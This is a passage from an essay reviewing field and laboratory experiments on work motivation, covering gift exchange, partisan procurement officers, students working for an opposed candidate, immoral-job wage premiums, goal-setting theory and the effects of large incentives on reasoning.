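*Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (Atkin, Schoar and Shinde, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that randomly assigned data-entry workers in Chennai, India, to work full-time at home or in an office. Those at home were 18% less productive. Most of the gap was there from the first day, and the rest arose because people in the office learned faster. But a home may be noisy or crowded as well as unsupervised, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with willingness to work.

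Neither experiment does much to change the conclusion from the call centre. Some people work less hard when they are monitored less, while others work just as hard, and the difference probably depends on the type of job as well as the person.

The Trip.com study stands out because it covers software engineers, who spend much of their time working out how to do something. An installer on piece rates, by contrast, fits more windshields by a method he already knows, and a teacher with a camera mainly has to turn up. Solving a crime can take planning too, but arrest counts don't show whether the disappointed officers thought less carefully about their cases or just spent less time on them. Economists have mostly studied jobs whose output is easy to count, and in those jobs it is hard to see how well anyone plans.

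## Studies that change whose goal the work serves

Studies can test more directly whether people care about an assigned goal by keeping the task and the pay the same and changing who gains from the work, or how much. In the table of predictions, the clearest sign of identification was working harder when the employer gains more. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2022) reports three field experiments that varied both the worker's pay and the employer's gain.

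### Envelopes for charity

For the largest of their in-person experiments, the researchers hired 446 people to stuff envelopes on the University of Chicago campus. The job lasted only one day, so nobody had reason to work hard in the hope of keeping it. Each worker completed ten 20-minute batches, mostly fundraising letters for three charities but also two batches of advertising for a grocery store. Workers were paid nothing, 10 cents or 20 cents per envelope, depending on the batch, and a fixed payment kept an average worker's earnings roughly the same across batches.

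Two of the batches were for training, and the researchers told the workers that those envelopes would be thrown away. At the same piece rate, workers stuffed 10% more envelopes when a charity was going to post them. The training batch always came first, so practice may explain part of the increase, although output was otherwise fairly flat by that time of day.

In other batches, a donor had promised to match whatever the letters raised, so each envelope would bring the charity about 60 cents instead of 30. The workers knew this, but their output rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance. Raising the piece rate from zero to 20 cents increased output by 12%. At the same piece rate, they worked slightly harder for the grocery store than for the charities, so the cause itself didn't seem to motivate them much either.

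So the workers seem to have cared about whether anyone would use their envelopes, but hardly at all about how much good the envelopes would do.

### Warm glow and altruism

DellaVigna and colleagues express this difference in a model similar to the one for the delivery manager's bonus. A worker who stuffs *e* envelopes gets

*L + p·e − C(e) + A·e*

Here *L* is her fixed payment, *p* is her pay per envelope, and *C(e)* is the burden of her effort. *A* is what each envelope is worth to her apart from the pay. She speeds up until the added burden of one more envelope equals *p + A*.

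If she is an altruist, *A* depends on what the charity gains. When an envelope brings in *v* and the charity pays her *p* for it,

*A = α(v − p)*

where *α* is the value she places on a dollar for the charity, compared with a dollar for herself. If she works for a warm glow, *A* is the satisfaction of doing her part, and it stays the same when *v* doubles.

An extra 20 cents of pay produced about 4 more envelopes, while an extra 30 cents for the charity produced 0.6. A cent for the charity was therefore about a tenth as motivating as a cent for the worker, which puts *α* at roughly 0.1. When the researchers used all of the data, the estimate fell to −0.01, with a standard error of 0.04, so even this small amount of altruism disappeared. The warm glow, by contrast, was worth about 14 cents an envelope, more than the lower piece rate.

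"Warm glow" here could mean pleasure in helping, a wish to look generous, or a belief that people should work properly when someone has hired them. The last is very close to a compliance motive, and the experiment can't separate them.

Altruism was also hard to detect in this experiment because stronger motivation barely changed how fast people stuffed envelopes. Output rose by only about 0.1% when *p + A* rose by 1% (an elasticity of about 0.1). At that rate, doubling a worker's entire motivation would raise her output by about 7%. Even a pure altruist with no piece rate would work only about 7% faster if the donor doubled the charity's gain, and a worker who cared less about the charity would be almost impossible to distinguish from one who didn't care at all.

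### Staying late

The researchers therefore measured how much extra work people would do, which people vary much more readily. They paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry and then asked whether they would stay for up to another hour. People who were offered no pay for the extra time stayed an average of 2.5 minutes. At 25 cents a minute the average was 15.6 minutes, and at 50 cents it was 29.9. The researchers also told half of the workers that getting the extra data that day was "really valuable to us". This added about two minutes, which again could be chance.

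An online version gave a more precise answer. About 2,000 people earned $1.60 for checking 40 postal addresses of the university's alumni, and the researchers then invited them to check up to 20 more. They checked 3.8 on average without pay and 8.4 for one cent per address. Some workers had learned that each address saved the university about 5 cents, and others that it saved about 10. Those who heard the higher figure checked 0.7 fewer addresses (standard error 0.4), so an extra 5 cents for the employer had less effect than one cent for the worker. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the higher figure may have made people less satisfied with their own pay.

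Unexpected gifts worked better. A $15 bonus or a thermos flask kept the data-entry workers working four to seven minutes longer, and a 40-cent bonus led the online workers to check about two more addresses. Both groups responded to how their employer had treated them, as the New Jersey police officers had, and much less to what the employer stood to gain.

By that test, these workers showed little sign of identification. But they had known their employer for a few hours at most, and the experiments covered only how strangers behave when they take on a job, not what someone would do after years of training like West Point's. If an employer's instructions could simply replace a person's outermost goal, the instructions would have to work on strangers too, and someone whose outermost goal was an accurate address list would not check four more addresses and log off.

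The instrumental explanation doesn't fully fit the results either. Workers with no piece rate still filled envelopes, and workers on the same piece rate filled more when the envelopes had a use.

### A president from the other party

The temporary workers in Chicago had little reason to object to what their employers wanted, but civil servants in the United States often have one. After an election, most keep the same jobs and duties, but the new president may want things they voted against.

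Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied procurement officers, who choose the government's suppliers and monitor their contracts. They matched personnel files with voter registrations and with more than a million contracts that about 15,000 officers had set up between 2004 and 2019. This let them compare each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. When the presidency changes parties, one party's officers gain a president from their own party just as the other party's officers lose one, so events that affect everybody's contracts don't distort the comparison.

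The average contract ran 18.6% over its original cost. When the officer and the president were from different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the contract's original value, or about 6% of the average overrun. *Study finds the cost of partisanship among federal workers* (2021), a news report on an earlier version of the research, put the increase at about 8%. On a $100,000 contract, the published estimate adds roughly $1,000 to an overrun of around $18,000.

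The effect was larger for contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's judgement probably matters more, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect it for smaller ones. They found no difference in delays overall, but among contracts that officers expected to last 148 days or more, having a president from the other party lengthened delays by about 4% of the average delay. Cost overruns rose by similar amounts around the Bush-Obama and Obama-Trump transitions, so neither one party's officers nor dislike of one president explains them.

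An officer who worked only for her career should have done equally well under both presidents. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers of the president's party got easier contracts, lighter workloads or greater rewards for good results. They think morale is a more likely explanation. In a large survey of federal employees, people who were probably Democrats said they were more willing to put in effort, and felt closer to their department's mission, when a Democrat was president.

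This part of the evidence is weaker. The survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's politics from their sex, minority status and department. The same people also reported more feedback from their supervisors and more trust when their party held the White House, so some of the improvement may have come from how their bosses treated them rather than from agreement with the president's aims.

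This does not show that people work about 94% as well for a goal they oppose. Most contracts have little to do with the president's politics. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, often buys hazardous waste cleanup, and an officer may want the site clean whoever is in office. The supplier also does most of the work, so an officer could probably neglect a contract badly before its cost rose much. And people who choose the civil service usually know that they will serve both parties, which may put off those who would mind the most.

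### Letters for the other candidate

We can learn more from a task that directly helps the side a person opposes. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, set up such a task at Middlebury College in Vermont during the 2012 presidential election. They surveyed students about their politics, and about two weeks later brought 207 of them into a laboratory. The students first spent 15 minutes preparing letters to the college's donors, so that the researchers could measure their speed. They then spent 15 minutes addressing and filling envelopes for a presidential campaign's letters to independent voters in a contested Ohio county. The researchers randomly assigned each student to work for Obama or Romney.

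Some students received a flat $20. Others received $20 plus either 50 cents or a dollar for each letter. The two piece rates had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| Average letters in 15 minutes | Flat pay | Flat pay plus a piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred party's candidate | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Working for the other party's candidate | 6.3 | 11.8 |

With flat pay, students working for the side they didn't support produced less than half as many letters as supporters did. Paying those students a piece rate added about 5.4 letters, or roughly two-thirds of the gap. But supporters also worked a little faster for a piece rate, so the gap was still 4.8 letters when both groups had one.

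Of the 103 students working for the other party's candidate, 35 completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 working for their own party's candidate. Most of the students in the first group who were on flat pay still completed some letters, even though doing more earned them nothing extra. They may have felt they had agreed to do a job, or they may have been bored.

Among the students who did work and earned a piece rate, supporters completed less than one letter more than opponents, after allowing for differences in speed and background. Politics barely slowed down students who had agreed to help the other side and had a reason to work quickly. This is good evidence that people can use a skill for a goal they dislike, though filling envelopes takes very little planning. The comparison also leaves out the students who refused, and politics may well have slowed them down the most if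 they had worked.

How strongly the students felt also mattered. In the earlier survey, they could divide a possible $100 prize between themselves and a candidate. Those who gave nothing, and so presumably cared less, later completed an average of 12.8 letters. Among those who gave something, supporters averaged 15.8 letters and opponents 7.3, so opposing the goal reduced output more than supporting it increased it. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so the givers and non-givers may have differed in other ways.

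Other experiments fit this pattern reasonably well. In *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, people chose higher effort when it produced a donation to charity than when it didn't, whether they or somebody else had picked the charity. Most charities are easy to support, so working for a charity someone else chose is very different from working for a candidate you want to lose. But how well a project matches a person's mission can matter even among good causes. Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, found that employees of a humanitarian organisation chose more effort, at any given piece rate, when the project matched their mission better.

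Identifying with an organisation also seems to help people persist. *The Persistence of Prosocial Work Effort as a Function of Mission Match* describes an experiment that gave participants unreasonable performance targets. Participants' identification with the particular organisation they were working for predicted their persistence better than how much they said self-sacrifice motivated them. People who identify with an organisation may also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment to a campaign would provide.

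### Jobs that people turn down

Carpenter and Gong could count the students who did no work because they had brought them into the room. An ordinary employer never meets most of the people who would refuse to work for it. Romney's campaign, for example, would not have met most of the Democrats who were unwilling to work for it.

This makes employees look more directable than people in general. An observer who saw only the students who filled at least one envelope would have thought that opposing the candidate reduced a student's output by about a quarter, because the opponents in that group averaged 10.8 letters with flat pay. With the refusers included, the reduction was more than half.

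Benito's task list has the same weakness. He and his employer chose each other, so the list doesn't show how many different things he would do for an organisation he despised.

If people avoid jobs they find objectionable, employers offering those jobs should have to pay more. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral various industries were. Industries with worse ratings, such as tobacco and weapons, tended to pay more. After adjustment for workers' experience and other characteristics, each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality went with hourly wages 7% to 15% higher, depending on the industries and the people rating them. But these industries may be unpleasant or risky in ways the adjustments missed.

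The researchers created small labour markets in a laboratory in Zurich to isolate the moral objection. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a client. In the neutral version, the worker had to recommend an option that would earn the client money and increase a donation for treating children with malaria. In the immoral version, the worker had to recommend the only option that would earn the client nothing and reduce the donation, while telling the client it was the best one. Both versions took the same effort. Over 15 rounds, the six workers in each market stated the wages they would accept.

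Wages for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, as the researchers had predicted from supply and demand. Dishonest advice paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the premium did not shrink as the workers watched others earn it.

Before they knew about the jobs, the participants played a separate game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense. Those who lied were later more likely to offer to do the dishonest job, offering 91% of the time compared with 62% for the others. More than a fifth of the others never offered, even though they could have asked for as much as 50 francs. Almost everyone in both groups was willing to do the honest job.

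An offer of 50 francs might still have tempted them. The going wage was only about five or six francs, so anyone who asked for 50 would almost certainly not have got the job, and would have lost nothing more by refusing outright. Still, many people repeatedly passed up work that would have taken them a moment and earned them about three francs a round, after the 2.50 francs that the experiment deducted as the cost of doing one job.

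They might have refused in order to protect the children's donation, since a firm that couldn't find a worker couldn't give bad advice. Schneider and colleagues tested this in another experiment. The immoral job was to select a false statement about gun deaths for other people to read, and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computerised workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing didn't prevent either. A worker who accepted could reduce the amount moved, at a small cost to herself, so a person who cared only about the result had a good reason to apply.

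The more honest participants still tended to stay away. They seem to have cared more about their own part in the work than about the outcome, much like the envelope stuffers who wanted their work to count but ignored how much it raised.

Workers who took the gun job still acted on their own values. They gave up money to reduce the job's harm more often than workers in a comparable beneficial job did to increase its benefit. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the immoral job attracted people who had shown less concern about lying. They suggest that these workers felt able to afford it because of their higher wages, or wanted to make up for taking the job.

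Refusing a job doesn't show that a person would be bad at it. The students who completed no letters for the other candidate had just prepared about as many for the college as everyone else, so they knew how. Refusals aren't evidence against the planning claim, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a principal can get a person to pursue any goal. A weapons company may have thousands of skilled, hard-working employees, but they are the people who were willing to work there for the wages it offers. We can infer little from their success about what the people who never applied would have done.

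## Goal-setting experiments

The Vermont students who filled no envelopes objected to the goal on political grounds. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which hardly anyone objects to the goal. The experimenters give some people a target, such as 50 sit-ups, and see whether they do better than people without one. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory to explain the results, in a 1990 book and a shorter 2002 account. Its main claim is that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best.

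Locke and Latham gave four reasons why specific, difficult goals improve performance. People with such a goal focus on work that counts towards it, try harder, keep going for longer, and look for better methods. People told only to "do your best" decide for themselves what their best is, and may settle for an ordinary result. The search for better methods matters most for the claim that people can plan towards an assigned goal, because someone can try harder or longer without working out anything new.

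### Logging trucks in Oklahoma

Latham (2001) recalled that he came to Locke's laboratory studies through a question about how to motivate pulpwood workers. He and James Baldes then tried goal setting with logging crews in Oklahoma. *The Practical Significance of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (2023), a summary of their 1975 paper of that name, describes six logging operations with six trucks each. The crews cut down trees, dragged them to a loading point, put them on a truck and drove them to a mill, which weighed the load.

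The law limited how much a logging truck could carry. Because logs vary in size, crews had to judge when they were close to the limit, and they usually stopped well short. When the company asked them only to do their best, the average load was about 60% of the legal net weight. The company then set a goal of 94%. Loads rose to about 80% in the first month, fell to 70% in the second, and passed 90% in the third, where they stayed. Latham and Baldes estimated that without the increase, the company would have had to spend a quarter of a million dollars on extra trucks to carry the same amount of wood.

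The crews got praise for heavier loads but no extra money, and the company promised not to punish anyone who missed the goal. The drivers later explained that they had carried less wood in the second month to test this promise. Someone whose ultimate goal was a full truck would not have done that. The drivers accepted the target while still looking after their own interests.

Some drivers also suggested small changes to the trucks to help them judge the weight of a load. This is better evidence of planning than heavier loads alone, because nobody had told them how to reach 94%. But the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the improvement. The crews also may not have known before the goal was set that the company cared about half-empty trucks.

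### How much a goal helps

Randomised experiments give a more reliable estimate. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined the results of 384 tests, which had 16,523 participants in total. In each test, researchers gave a goal to only some participants and otherwise treated everyone alike. On average, those with a goal did better by 0.34 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with a goal ahead of about 63% of people without one.

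Difficult goals had an effect of 0.45, while easy and moderate goals each had an effect of 0.25. Earlier reviews estimated the benefit of a specific goal at 0.42 to 0.56. Most of those reviews included studies without random assignment, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

Even the lower figure may be slightly too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. But the effect was still 0.38 in tests with at least 35 people in each group, so missing studies are unlikely to explain the whole effect. In nearly every test, the experimenters also knew, or may have known, which participants had a goal, and could have encouraged them more.

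Very few of these tests offered any reward, so the simplest instrumental explanation, that participants worked toward the goal to get a reward, fits the results poorly. Indifference between puzzles would explain why unrewarded participants did whichever one the experimenter chose, but not why they tried harder when they had a target.

A compliance motive would explain it better. Goals had a larger effect when people set them in public, when they set them face to face rather than through a computer, and when someone else monitored progress. Epton and colleagues suggest that the real or imagined presence of other people strengthens the effect. Byrnes's account of approval predicts the same. But these are comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways, and only 22 of the tests involved monitoring by someone else.

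Goals also worked best on exactly what they specified. The effect was 0.37 when researchers measured the goal itself and 0.18 when they measured something less directly related, such as the weight of people whose goal was to resist certain foods. We would expect this if people pursue the target and give little thought to its purpose, but also if they care about the purpose and resisting a few snacks doesn't do much for their weight.

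### Assigned goals and chosen goals

Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel their actions are their own, so goals they choose should motivate them more than goals others set. Epton and colleagues found no difference between assigned goals, self-set goals and goals set together with someone else. They note that participants who set their own goals may have chosen badly, since hardly any of the studies taught them how to set one.

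Latham had already argued with the Israeli psychologist Miriam Erez about this in the 1980s. Letting people help set their goals made little difference to their commitment or performance in Latham's experiments, but a considerable difference in Erez's. *It Was Science at Its Best*, an article by Christopher Castille for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how they settled most of the dispute. With Locke as mediator, they read each other's studies closely and listed everything that might explain their conflicting results. For instance, Erez had used group discussions, while Latham's participants had talked with one supervisor or experimenter. Erez had also worked in Israel, where people may value group decisions more than in North America.

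Latham and Erez noticed another difference only when they compared exactly what each had said to participants. Latham thanked people for taking part, told them which company had asked for the research, and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez told people what score to attain and how many minutes they had.

Latham, Erez and Locke published four joint experiments in 1988. How the experimenter worded an assigned goal mattered most. When the experimenter explained the goal and encouraged people to accept it, which the researchers called "tell and sell", it worked as well as a goal that people had helped to set. A curt instruction worked less well. Most of the other differences they tested had little effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance.

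If an instruction simply replaces a person's goal, it is hard to explain why the friendlier version worked better than the curt one, which named the target just as clearly. But the friendlier version combined a reason with politeness and encouragement, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the reason.

Erez had also asked half of her participants to set their own goals before she gave them new ones, and these participants were less committed to the new goals. The researchers thought the participants might have felt misled, especially when the new goal was very high. In this respect they differed from a route planner, where the old destination has no effect on the new one. In the joint experiments, however, setting their own goals first affected only participants' reported commitment. They performed about as well whether or not the experimenter had overruled them.

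Participants probably worked toward their assigned goals partly because they had so little to object to. In the tests that Epton and colleagues collected, most of the tasks were short and harmless, and the people doing them had volunteered. 67% of the samples were university students. About half of the tests used mental tasks, such as getting through a maze in a certain number of moves, and many of the others involved building Lego models or sports such as archery. On average, researchers measured the results about two weeks after setting the goal, and none followed people for more than a year.

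A student who volunteers for an experiment has more or less agreed to any harmless task before hearing what it is. Nearly all of these goals therefore fall within what Simon calls her zone of acceptance. The experiments show that, within that zone, a stranger can direct people about as well as they can direct themselves. If the researchers had asked for something many students opposed, giving a reason in a friendly tone might have worked much less well.

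### What makes people commit to a goal

Locke and Latham call a person's determination to reach a goal "goal commitment", and they consider it necessary for the goal to work, particularly when the goal is hard. People are more likely to commit to a goal when someone with a legitimate right to direct them sets it, when they understand why it matters, and when they believe they can reach it. Pay can help too, but a bonus only for complete success may lead people to give up on a very hard goal once they see that they will miss it.

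Authority, reasons and pay all depend on something the person already values. If the director of the mail-order firm explains that he wants deliveries in three days because customers are leaving for a faster competitor, the manager may accept the goal because she cares about the firm, or because she likes a boss who explains himself. She may also privately decide that three days is unrealistic and aim for four. Locke and Latham found that assigned goals affect performance largely through the personal goals people set in response, so we should expect her result to depend more on her own target than on his.

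The role of confidence is especially hard to explain if assigned goals replace the ones people already have. If the manager wanted only short delivery times, poor odds would give her no reason to give up, because she would have nothing else to spend her effort on. So if she drops the goal because it looks hopeless, she must want other things too. People seem to treat an assigned goal as a proposal, which they assess using the goals and beliefs they already have.

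The evidence on commitment does not clearly support the theory. In 27 tests where researchers set a goal and also asked people to affirm their commitment to it, the effect was 0.20, compared with 0.34 for goal setting alone. Goals also had less effect in studies where researchers asked people, before they started, how committed they felt. Epton and colleagues suggest that the question may have made some participants realise they weren't committed, so they put in little effort. If so, the result supports the idea that assigned goals work through acceptance, but nobody has shown that this happened.

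A student can also say "I will" to please the experimenter without being committed to the goal. Only one of the 27 tests used a difficult goal, the kind for which Locke and Latham expect commitment to matter most. These results are therefore a weak test of their claim. The joint experiments are still the better evidence. In them, the way the experimenter presented the goal changed both commitment and performance.

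### Goals that interfere with learning

People can accept a goal wholeheartedly and do worse because of it. *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill Acquisition* (Kanfer and Ackerman, 1988) reports three experiments in which 1,010 United States Air Force trainees learned a computer simulation of air traffic control. The trainees had to land planes while following a set of rules, and the researchers counted landings and errors. Some trainees received a performance goal early in practice, and others later.

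Kanfer and Ackerman reasoned that people have limited attention and that a new task takes up nearly all of it. At first, learners have to remember the rules and think through each step, so they are slow and make mistakes. With practice, the steps merge and need less attention. A trainee who keeps checking her score against a target in the first hour has less attention left for learning the rules, but an hour or two later she has enough to spare for checking.

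In experiments that Kanfer and Ackerman published in 1989, goals set at the intermediate stage of practice helped both high-ability and low-ability trainees. Goals set early did not help, and trainees who were told only to do their best did better than those given early goals. Locke and Latham later described the experiments as a case where a performance goal interfered with learning.

These results count against a simple version of the goal slot, in which taking on a new goal uses none of the planner's capacity. In people, keeping a target in mind uses some of the same attention as working out how to reach it. The results also suggest that much of people's competence at an assigned goal comes from practice, since the same trainee could make good use of a target only after she had learned the procedures. This fits well with Wentworth's claim that people mostly reuse stored solutions. His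 planner can still be general, but it may need some time with a new task before a demanding target helps.

For unfamiliar tasks, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, which asks people to find a certain number of ways to do the task rather than to reach a certain result. In an experiment published in 2004 by Gerard Seijts, Latham and colleagues, business students ran a simulated mobile-phone company. Students whose goal was to find and use several strategies for gaining market share ended up with more of it than students whose goal was a particular share. Those with the learning goal did better at what the experimenters ultimately wanted because they weren't aiming at it directly.

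Learning goals can hurt performance in groups, however. *Goal Setting in Teams* describes an experiment in which 80 four-person teams worked on a command-and-control simulation. Teams with specific learning goals did worse than teams with specific performance goals or teams that were just trying to learn as much as they could. The gap was wider on more complex tasks, and differences in how well the teams coordinated explained it. Teammates who are each looking for new methods may find it harder to predict what the others will do.

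It is less clear whether goals generally help less on complex tasks. A 1987 review by Robert Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.69 for simple tasks and 0.48 for highly complex ones. Epton and colleagues found 0.26 and 0.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But researchers usually judge complexity by counting a task's parts, not by whether the task is new to the person doing it. An experienced controller may find a busy airport easier than a trainee finds a quiet one, so Epton and colleagues' figures don't contradict the Air Force experiments.

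Recent criticism has focused on this problem of unfamiliar tasks. *The (Over)use of SMART Goals for Physical Activity Promotion* (Swann et al., 2023) argues that the common advice to give people specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited exercise goals has little basis in theory or evidence and ignores other kinds of goal. For someone who has never exercised regularly, a learning goal, such as finding three kinds of exercise they enjoy, may be more useful than a target of 10,000 steps a day. An earlier paper, *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, makes a broader criticism. It compares goal setting to a strong medicine that needs careful prescription because it can do systematic harm, including by encouraging people to cheat.

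## Experiments on incentives and the quality of thinking

In Armstrong's example, a man with a gun to his head keeps his intelligence while he works for the gunman. If people generally work this way, their reasons for pursuing a goal shouldn't affect how well they think about it. Goal-setting experiments mostly change the target rather than the reason, but experiments on incentives change the reason by giving people the same problem and paying some of them more for solving it.

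A poor result under one incentive can have several causes. Suppose the delivery manager works only for a bonus and never notices that parcels sit in the warehouse over the weekend. She may have spent too little time on the problem, or spent plenty of time but thought badly, perhaps because she was worrying about the money. Or she may have thought well about something else, such as how to make her figures look good. Only the second cause, bad thinking at full effort, would count directly against Armstrong, because a person who makes little effort or thinks about something else can still be as intelligent as before.

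### Higher stakes

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, pay had no effect on average performance. They included studies from four leading economics journals and others they happened to know of, so their count is only a rough guide.

They explain the results by comparing thinking to production, with effort as the labour and know-how as the capital. Effort helps only if people have the know-how the task requires and room to improve. One of their examples is close to Wentworth's route planning. Someone looking for the cheapest series of stagecoach rides to a destination can add up the cost of every route. If she knows the right method, she can instead work backwards from the destination, which takes much less effort. If she doesn't know it, a bonus may persuade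 her to add up more routes, but she still won't learn the method in an hour.

In one of the experiments they reviewed, people had to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned ten cents per correct item, with a further prize for the top five, worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8. The incentives made less difference when people only had to pick the checks out of a longer list (16.3 compared with 15.8), because trying harder helps people search their memory but does little to help them recognise an item.

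Most of these experiments involved small sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested a much larger sum with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of another type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, depending on their session. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income.

One question was about breast cancer screening. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. The probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore 8/(8 + 95), or about 8%, but most people give a far higher figure. Some students saw the numbers as counts like these, and others saw them as percentages.

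Another question showed four cards, marked 3, 8, green and brown, and a claim that every card with an even number is green on the back. To test the claim, you need to turn over the 8 and the brown card, but people often choose the green one. A version with a more familiar setting asked which drinkers in a bar to check for being under age. Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

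Students who could win the large bonus spent 39% longer on the questions than those who could win the small one.

| Question | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 |
| Screening, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 |
| Screening, as counts | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, with drinkers | 59% | +2.8 |

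Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The students also estimated quantities, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, after seeing a number they knew was arbitrary. That number influenced their guesses just as much when the bonus was large. Researchers whom Enke and colleagues asked for forecasts expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

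A student who spent an extra minute on a problem was only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues concluded that solving the harder questions requires looking at them in the right way, which people cannot easily do just by trying harder. A trick question is different because anyone who pauses to check the tempting answer can see that it is wrong.

These results support the planning claim. Once people want to succeed enough to try, wanting it more seems to make little difference to their competence. A principal can therefore get good thinking from people who care only moderately about the goal.

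But a larger bonus changes how strongly someone is motivated, though it may not change the kind of motive she has. Students offered no bonus had still volunteered, and may have wanted to look clever. The questions also took only a few minutes each. Camerer and Hogarth point out that laboratory experiments give people little time to build skills, whereas someone with a strong reason to succeed at a job can take classes, ask for advice and practise. Over a year, a manager who cares about deliveries could become better at planning them than one who doesn't.

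What people learn may also be quite narrow. In an experiment on auctions, groups of three bidders gradually learned to bid less, so that the winner wouldn't overpay. When the groups grew to six, the bidders bid more, although they should have bid even less because the highest of six guesses is more likely to be far too high. The result fits Wentworth's claim that heuristics depend on the environment far more than on the goal, since the bidders did badly in the larger groups even though their goal was the same. But it also suggests that people may need to relearn a good deal when an assignment puts them in even a slightly different environment.

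### Prizes for insight

In some experiments, a reward made people solve problems more slowly. The best known uses a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. You get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. This is hard to see because the box looks like a mere container for the tacks.

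In 1962 Sam Glucksberg gave people a puzzle and offered some of them a prize for solving it quickly. In 1997 dollars, the prize was about $24 for each person in the fastest quarter and $94 for the fastest person. According to Camerer and Hogarth, 22 people solved the puzzle without a prize and 16 with one, and the average time was 7.4 minutes without a prize and 11.1 minutes with one. The prize probably didn't make people try less, because it improved performance on easier problems.

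The prize rewarded speed, so it may have encouraged people to rush into obvious methods. A 1979 experiment by Kenneth McGraw and John McCullers avoided this by paying for correct answers. People solved nine puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method, and then a tenth that needed a different one. People offered money took 289 seconds on the tenth puzzle, compared with 181 for the others. The group offered money was slower to see the new solution, and extra time checking answers did not explain the gap.

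This is some evidence that people reasoned worse while trying as hard or harder. Psychologists often explain it this way: strong motivation narrows attention, which helps when you know what to do but hurts when you need an unusual idea. If so, Armstrong's claim may be less true of problems that call for a new approach, which are the ones that interest people who argue for a general planner. But Glucksberg's result depends on a difference of six people. Camerer and Hogarth expected the studies in which incentives did harm to be controversial, and suggested that researchers first try to replicate them.

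The experimenters assigned the puzzle to everyone, including those who did better without a reward, so neither experiment shows that assigned goals make people think worse.

### Very large bonuses

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reported that very large bonuses could reduce performance on many kinds of task. The details below come from the 2005 working paper. In a rural town in India, 87 people played six games that tested memory, creativity or physical skill. Depending on their group, they earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees for doing very well at a game. The average person in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month.

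People in the 4-rupee group reached the top standard in 25.6% of games, compared with 22.2% in the 40-rupee group and 6.3% in the 400-rupee group. In one game, players had two minutes to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. A quarter of the 4-rupee group and a third of the 40-rupee group succeeded, but nobody in the 400-rupee group did.

The villagers probably wanted 400 rupees very much, but the games could not show how hard they tried. An experiment with 24 MIT students gives better evidence of effort. In one task, the students alternately pressed two keys as fast as they could for four minutes. In the other, they looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10. They could earn up to $30 per task in one round and up to $300 in the other. With more money available, they did better at pressing keys and worse at finding pairs. The money evidently made them try harder at the keys, so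 they probably didn't do worse at adding for lack of effort. We can't tell from the experiment whether they reasoned badly or were distracted by thoughts of $300.

In a third experiment, 39 students at the University of Chicago were paid 33 cents for each anagram they solved. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three when working privately and 0.67 when standing in front of the group. If the compliance explanation is right and the manager works for other people's approval, having those people watch her may make her want to do well but also make her think less clearly.

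A reason to be cautious about these results is that Dan Ariely, the first of the bonus paper's four authors, also co-wrote a 2002 paper whose data are now in doubt. That paper reported that people proofread better when somebody else set them evenly spaced deadlines. A new experiment failed to replicate this, and in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) concluded that the original data showed tampering. For example, 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of three documents. Ariely has acknowledged "serious anomalies", and he and his co-author have asked the journal to retract the paper.

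Their post does not discuss the bonus experiments, and local research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses ran the one in India. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on these experiments without independent replications. The Nairobi study is a useful comparison, though Uri Gneezy worked on both it and the Indian study. It had 14 times as many participants as the Indian study and offered a bonus worth more than a month's income, yet performance didn't fall significantly on any question. The Nairobi students had plenty of time, while the villagers had strict time limits, so large stakes may do more harm when people perform under pressure.

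### Small payments

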